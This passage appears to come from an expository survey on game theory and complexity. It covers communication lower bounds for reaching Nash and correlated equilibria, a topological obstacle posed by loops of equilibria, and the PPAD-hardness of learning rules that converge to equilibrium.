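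The standard example is disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the same m items and want to know whether they have an item in common. Any deterministic protocol needs at least m bits. There are 2ᵐ cases in which Bob holds exactly the items that Alice lacks, and the correct answer in each is no. Suppose that two of these cases, one where Alice holds S and one where she holds T, led to the same exchange of messages. Each message depends only on the sender's own set and the earlier messages, so the exchange would also be the same if Alice held S and Bob held the items missing from T, or if Alice held T and Bob held the items missing from S. Alice and Bob would answer no in those last two cases, but since S and T differ, they have an item in common in at least one of them. So all 2ᵐ cases need different exchanges, which takes at least m bits.

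The impossibility proofs in earlier sections used the same kind of reasoning. In uncoupled learning, each player's input is his payoff function and his actions are his only messages. If C is the number of bits that players must exchange, T is the number of rounds they need and |A| is the number of action combinations, then

C / log₂|A| ≤ T ≤ C,

because each round conveys at least one bit and at most log₂|A| bits. With n players who have two actions each, a round conveys at most n bits. Hart and Mansour credit this connection to Conitzer and Sandholm, who used it for two-player games in 2004.

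### Exact equilibria

Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, proved that the number of bits uncoupled players must communicate to reach a pure or mixed Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, while the number needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially. They proved the bound for pure equilibria by turning the disjointness problem into a game.

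The game has an even number n of players, at least four, split into two teams. Each player has two actions. Alice holds a set S₁ of action combinations and Bob holds a set S₂. If the players' combination is in S₁, everyone in the first team gets 2. Otherwise, two members of that team play matching pennies with each other, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and the rest of the team gets 0. The second team's payoffs depend on S₂ in the same way.

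A combination in both sets gives everyone the highest payoff, so it is an equilibrium. At any other combination, at least one team is playing matching pennies, and the loser would gain by switching. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the combinations that S₁ and S₂ have in common. Alice can play for the whole first team, because its payoffs depend only on S₁, and Bob can play for the second. If the players had a procedure that found a pure equilibrium or reported that there was none, Alice and Bob could use it to solve disjointness for 2ⁿ items. The procedure must therefore exchange at least 2ⁿ bits, which takes at least 2ⁿ/n rounds. For 60 players, that is about 600 million years at one round per second.

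The signalling scheme described earlier covers one combination per round, so it takes about 2ⁿ rounds, which is close to this minimum. Systematic search is therefore close to the best that uncoupled players can do in the worst case.

The search for a pure equilibrium can be extremely long even in games that are certain to have one, so the difficulty is not only in establishing that a game has none. Hart and Mansour also study games in which players who improve their payoffs one at a time always end up at a pure equilibrium, whatever the order. With four actions per player, the number of bits still grows at least like 2^(n/2). In another version, they draw each player's preferences by tossing coins and find that the expected number of bits grows like 2ⁿ. That result depends on games without a pure equilibrium, so it does not show that players take long to find one in a typical game that has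 one.

For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour modify Jordan's game. The players again stand in a circle. Player 2 wants to mismatch player 1, and everyone else wants to match the player before him. Player 2 also gets a bonus when he and player 1 both show heads, and its size depends on what the other players show. In the only equilibrium, everyone except player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2, and player 1 does so with probability

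p₁ = 1/(2 − μ),

where μ is the average bonus over all combinations of the other players' actions.

With three players, the bonus can be either 0 or 1/2 when player 3 shows tails, and either 0 or 1/3 when he shows heads. This gives four possible payoff functions for player 2, with equilibrium probabilities for player 1 of 1/2, 6/11, 4/7 and 12/19. Player 1's payoffs are the same in all four games, so he needs two bits of information to know which probability to use. With n players there are 2ⁿ⁻² separate bonuses. Hart and Mansour make each one either 0 or the reciprocal of a different prime, so that every combination gives a different average. Player 1 then needs 2ⁿ⁻² bits, or about 268 million for 30 players. Only player 2 has this information, and he can send only one bit per round.

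This proof requires the equilibrium to be exact, because many of the possible equilibria are so close together that one would serve as an approximate equilibrium in place of another. Hart and Mansour say their methods do not seem able to handle approximate equilibria.

Players can find a correlated equilibrium without telling one another most of their payoffs, even though each payoff table has 2ⁿ entries in a game with n players and two actions each. Everyone privately runs the same algorithm, due to Papadimitriou, which proposes a mixed action for every player at each step. Each player then announces his own expected payoff from that proposal. If the payoffs are integers, the total number of bits is polynomial in n and in the length of the largest payoff. Finding a Nash equilibrium therefore takes exponentially many bits partly because of what Nash equilibrium requires, and not only because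 the tables are large.

### Approximate equilibria

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, players must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits to find an ε-equilibrium in games with n players and two actions each. This bound holds even if players may randomise their messages and a share ε of them need not be best-replying, even approximately. For two players with N actions each, the lower bound is a power of N.

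In the proof, the equilibrium lies at the end of a long path through a graph. Alice and Bob each have half of the information about where the path goes at every vertex. Babichenko and Rubinstein convert the path into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points reveal the path's ends. Ideally, Alice would choose a point x to be close to Bob's point y, and Bob would choose y to be close to f(x). In equilibrium, x, y and f(x) would then be nearly equal.

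Bob's payoffs would depend on f, but f depends partly on Alice's information, so each player's action also includes announcements. Bob names the vertex near x and announces his information about it, and Alice announces where the path goes from there. Bob's payoff uses her announcement to calculate f(x). Both players earn more when their announcements are correct, so the announcements are nearly always correct in any approximate equilibrium. A player who finds an approximate equilibrium has therefore found an end of a path.

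*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) raised the two-player lower bound for approximate equilibria almost to N², the amount of communication needed to announce a whole payoff table. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) reports that the corresponding bounds for pure and exact mixed equilibria are also of order N².

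| Target | Two players, N actions each | n players, two actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | At least of order N² | At least of order 2ⁿ |
| Exact mixed equilibrium | At least of order N² | At least of order 2ⁿ |
| ε-equilibrium, for small fixed ε | At least N to a power that approaches 2 as N grows | At least 2^(cn) for some c > 0 |
| Correlated equilibrium | At most of order N log N, for an approximate one | At most polynomial in n and the payoff length |

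Every N × N game has an approximate equilibrium that takes only about (log N)² bits to write down and that the players can verify by exchanging a constant number of bits. The only difficulty is finding it. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the players accept a coarse approximation, with ε of about 0.382, they can find one by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N.

### What unlimited memory can and cannot do

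These bounds count only communication between players. A player may remember every past round, know which round it is, carry out any calculation, and follow the procedure even when doing so lowers his payoff. The bounds for approximate equilibria therefore apply to Germano and Lugosi's rule, which uses unbounded memory.

These lower bounds also apply to rules that only keep players near equilibrium most of the time. If the players' behaviour at some date is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1/2, Alice and Bob can simulate play up to that date and report the current mixed actions. This gives them an ε-equilibrium with the same probability, so the date must be late in some games.

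No amount of memory makes the search quick in every large game, though it can be quick in special classes of games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* contrasts the two-player bound with the guarantee for zero-sum games, where a smoothed form of fictitious play reaches an approximate equilibrium much faster.

How serious the delay is depends on the number of players. Two players with 100 actions each have 10,000 payoffs apiece, which is a lot for people to convey through their actions but little for machines. The exponential bounds apply only to games with many players and payoff tables with no simple pattern. If 30 players have two actions each, and each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with the others, then each has only 29 × 4 = 116 numbers to announce. After these announcements everyone knows the whole game, and the remaining question is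 whether that is enough for them to reach equilibrium.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop uncoupledness altogether. They use the game mentioned earlier whose equilibria form a loop, a two-player game by Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
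| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, which form a closed circuit: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1). Only one player changes his action between each equilibrium and the next. He is indifferent between his two actions, and the other player's action is a best reply to any mixture of the two. Every such mixture therefore also gives an equilibrium, and the game has no others.

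Milionis and colleagues require that every equilibrium be a rest point. They also require a continuous function V that falls along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. In this game, no continuous, deterministic rule meets both requirements:

1. Since V falls everywhere except on the loop, the rule eventually carries every starting point into a thin tube around the loop.
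2. The space of all mixed actions has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point within it.
3. Now apply the rule, for long enough, to every stage of this shrinking. All the stages end up inside the tube, while the loop itself stays in place because its points are rest points. So one could also shrink the loop to a point inside the tube.
4. This is impossible, because the tube has a hole and the loop runs around it.

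Requiring V to be constant on the loop excludes even some rules that always converge. In this game, players who move straight towards one chosen equilibrium always reach an equilibrium. But some of their paths start right next to another equilibrium on the loop and lead away from it, so V would have to differ between the two equilibria. Milionis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a disc in which every point moves upwards until it stops at the rim. Small errors could push a point at the top along the rim to the bottom, from where it would cross the disc again. The theorem excludes rules that are robust against such errors, but not rules that merely converge from every starting point.

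A loop of equilibria is rare because almost any small change in the payoffs breaks it up. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to a set of games with positive volume, but only for learning rules that keep players' strategies fixed at every ε-equilibrium, and few rules do this.

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, gave conditions under which the result also holds for players with memory. The players' internal variables must range over a bounded space without holes, and there must be one state of these variables in which every equilibrium is a rest point. The target in the larger space, which includes these variables, is then the same loop, so the same argument applies. Players can avoid this obstacle by choosing at random, jumping, or heading for one selected equilibrium. They could also use their memory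 to pair the equilibria with different memory states, so that the target in the larger space no longer has a hole.

Soleymani and colleagues study games in which players choose points in a box. They consider equilibria that rule out only first-order gains from small deviations. The loops appear in this setting even in zero-sum games with quadratic payoffs. When the target is the set of approximate equilibria of this kind, the obstacle persists throughout an open set of such games.

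### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

The topological obstacle disappears for non-degenerate finite games, and Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that converge in all of them. The first is the straight-line rule from the last section. In the second, the equilibrium that players reach depends on where they start. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The construction orders them along some direction and cuts the space through every second one, so that each resulting slab contains one of the others. Players inside a slab move towards its equilibrium, and players on a cut move towards the equilibrium on that cut. Near the cuts, the rule blends the two motions to stay continuous.

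Anyone who wants to follow these rules must first know where the equilibria are. Biggar and colleagues use the complexity class PPAD to show that this makes the rules hard to compute. A search problem is in PPAD if one can reduce it to finding another endpoint in an enormous directed graph, given one endpoint and a quick way to look up each vertex's neighbours. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the path from the given endpoint must stop somewhere and a solution always exists. But nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one, and finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in the class.

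Suppose a computer could quickly calculate one step of the straight-line rule in any game. From any starting point, that step gives a line that passes through an equilibrium. Along this line, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game become quadratic inequalities in a single variable, which are easy to solve. The computer could therefore find an equilibrium after one step, and every problem in PPAD would have an efficient solution (P = PPAD).

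For the slab rule, the direction of movement at a random point almost surely leads straight to an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost surely does not if it has several. Calculating one step would therefore show whether the equilibrium is unique, which is NP-hard to decide. If a step could be calculated efficiently, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

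Biggar and colleagues suspect that every convergent rule has this defect. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if players can efficiently compute each step of some rule that converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The hardness of finding equilibria does not imply the conjecture, because the rule could take exponentially many steps that are each easy to compute.

They can prove a version of it for rules that come with a Lyapunov function. If both the rule and the function are easy to compute, then PPAD equals CLS, which most experts believe is a smaller class. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that local search can also solve, which means making small moves that each improve a score until no improving move is left. A Lyapunov function is such a score, so it would turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search. The theorem does not exclude a rule whose steps are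 easy to compute but whose Lyapunov function is hard to compute.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why the full conjecture may be difficult to prove. The two arguments above treat the rule as a black box that can be asked for the next step from any point. Suppose Alice claims to have a convergent rule, and Bob questions her about it to find an equilibrium. She can answer with tiny steps of a standard dynamic that he could have calculated himself. After polynomially many questions, her answers still fit a convergent rule, one that sends players straight to an equilibrium from everywhere except tiny regions around the points he asked about. If P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which Bob has learned nothing useful. A proof would therefore have to use more than answers to such questions.

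The conjecture appears to be open. Soleymani and colleagues cite the work in November 2026 without mentioning a proof or a refutation.

Each equilibrium of a non-degenerate two-player game has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, note that under a broad class of continuous-time learning rules, an isolated equilibrium can attract play from all nearby starting points only if its index is +1. They prove that finding an equilibrium with this index is as hard as any problem in PPADS, a class of problems that require finding the end of a path, not the start of another. This is at least as hard as finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

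For generic symmetric two-player games, *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) proves the converse, that every equilibrium of index +1 is locally stable under some short-sighted adjustment rule. When two players want to match coins, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. Toonsi and Shamma's players could learn this mixed equilibrium only with internally unstable components.

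### Information, topology and computation compared

| Obstacle | Assumptions | What the results exclude | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, without memory | Uncoupled, smooth, deterministic rules that use only current mixed actions | Exponentially stable convergence in every game near Jordan's game | Memory, or knowledge of the others' payoffs |
| Information, with any memory | Private payoffs, but no limit on memory, calculation or randomness | Quick arrival in every large game | Special classes of game, or correlated equilibrium as the target |
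| Topology | Continuous, deterministic rules that rest at every equilibrium, with all payoffs known | Convergence with a Lyapunov function that is constant on connected equilibria, in some degenerate games | Randomness, jumps, or one selected equilibrium |
| Computation | Steps that are easy to compute, and classes such as P and PPAD that really differ | The two families above, and rules with an easily computed Lyapunov function | Random search, and perhaps other rules if the conjecture is false |

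The results on information and topology are unconditional theorems. The computational results depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes, and the most general computational claim is still a conjecture. However, the computational results apply to players who know everything about the game, and they do not require the game to be degenerate.

Players following the two-round rule jump at random, which avoids the topological obstacle, and each step is easy to compute. But if a rule with easy steps could quickly reach exact equilibria in every two-player game, a computer could find those equilibria quickly by simulating the players, and the problems in PPAD would be easy. Babichenko and Rubinstein quote Kamal Jain's version of this argument, which is that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't.

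Computing an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game may take much longer than communicating the payoffs. If each player has N actions, the players can tell each other all their payoffs in about N² messages. For a small fixed ε, the best known algorithm then takes on the order of N^(log N) steps, and under a stronger assumption about PPAD, no algorithm does much better. For N = 1,000, N² is a million, while N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰.
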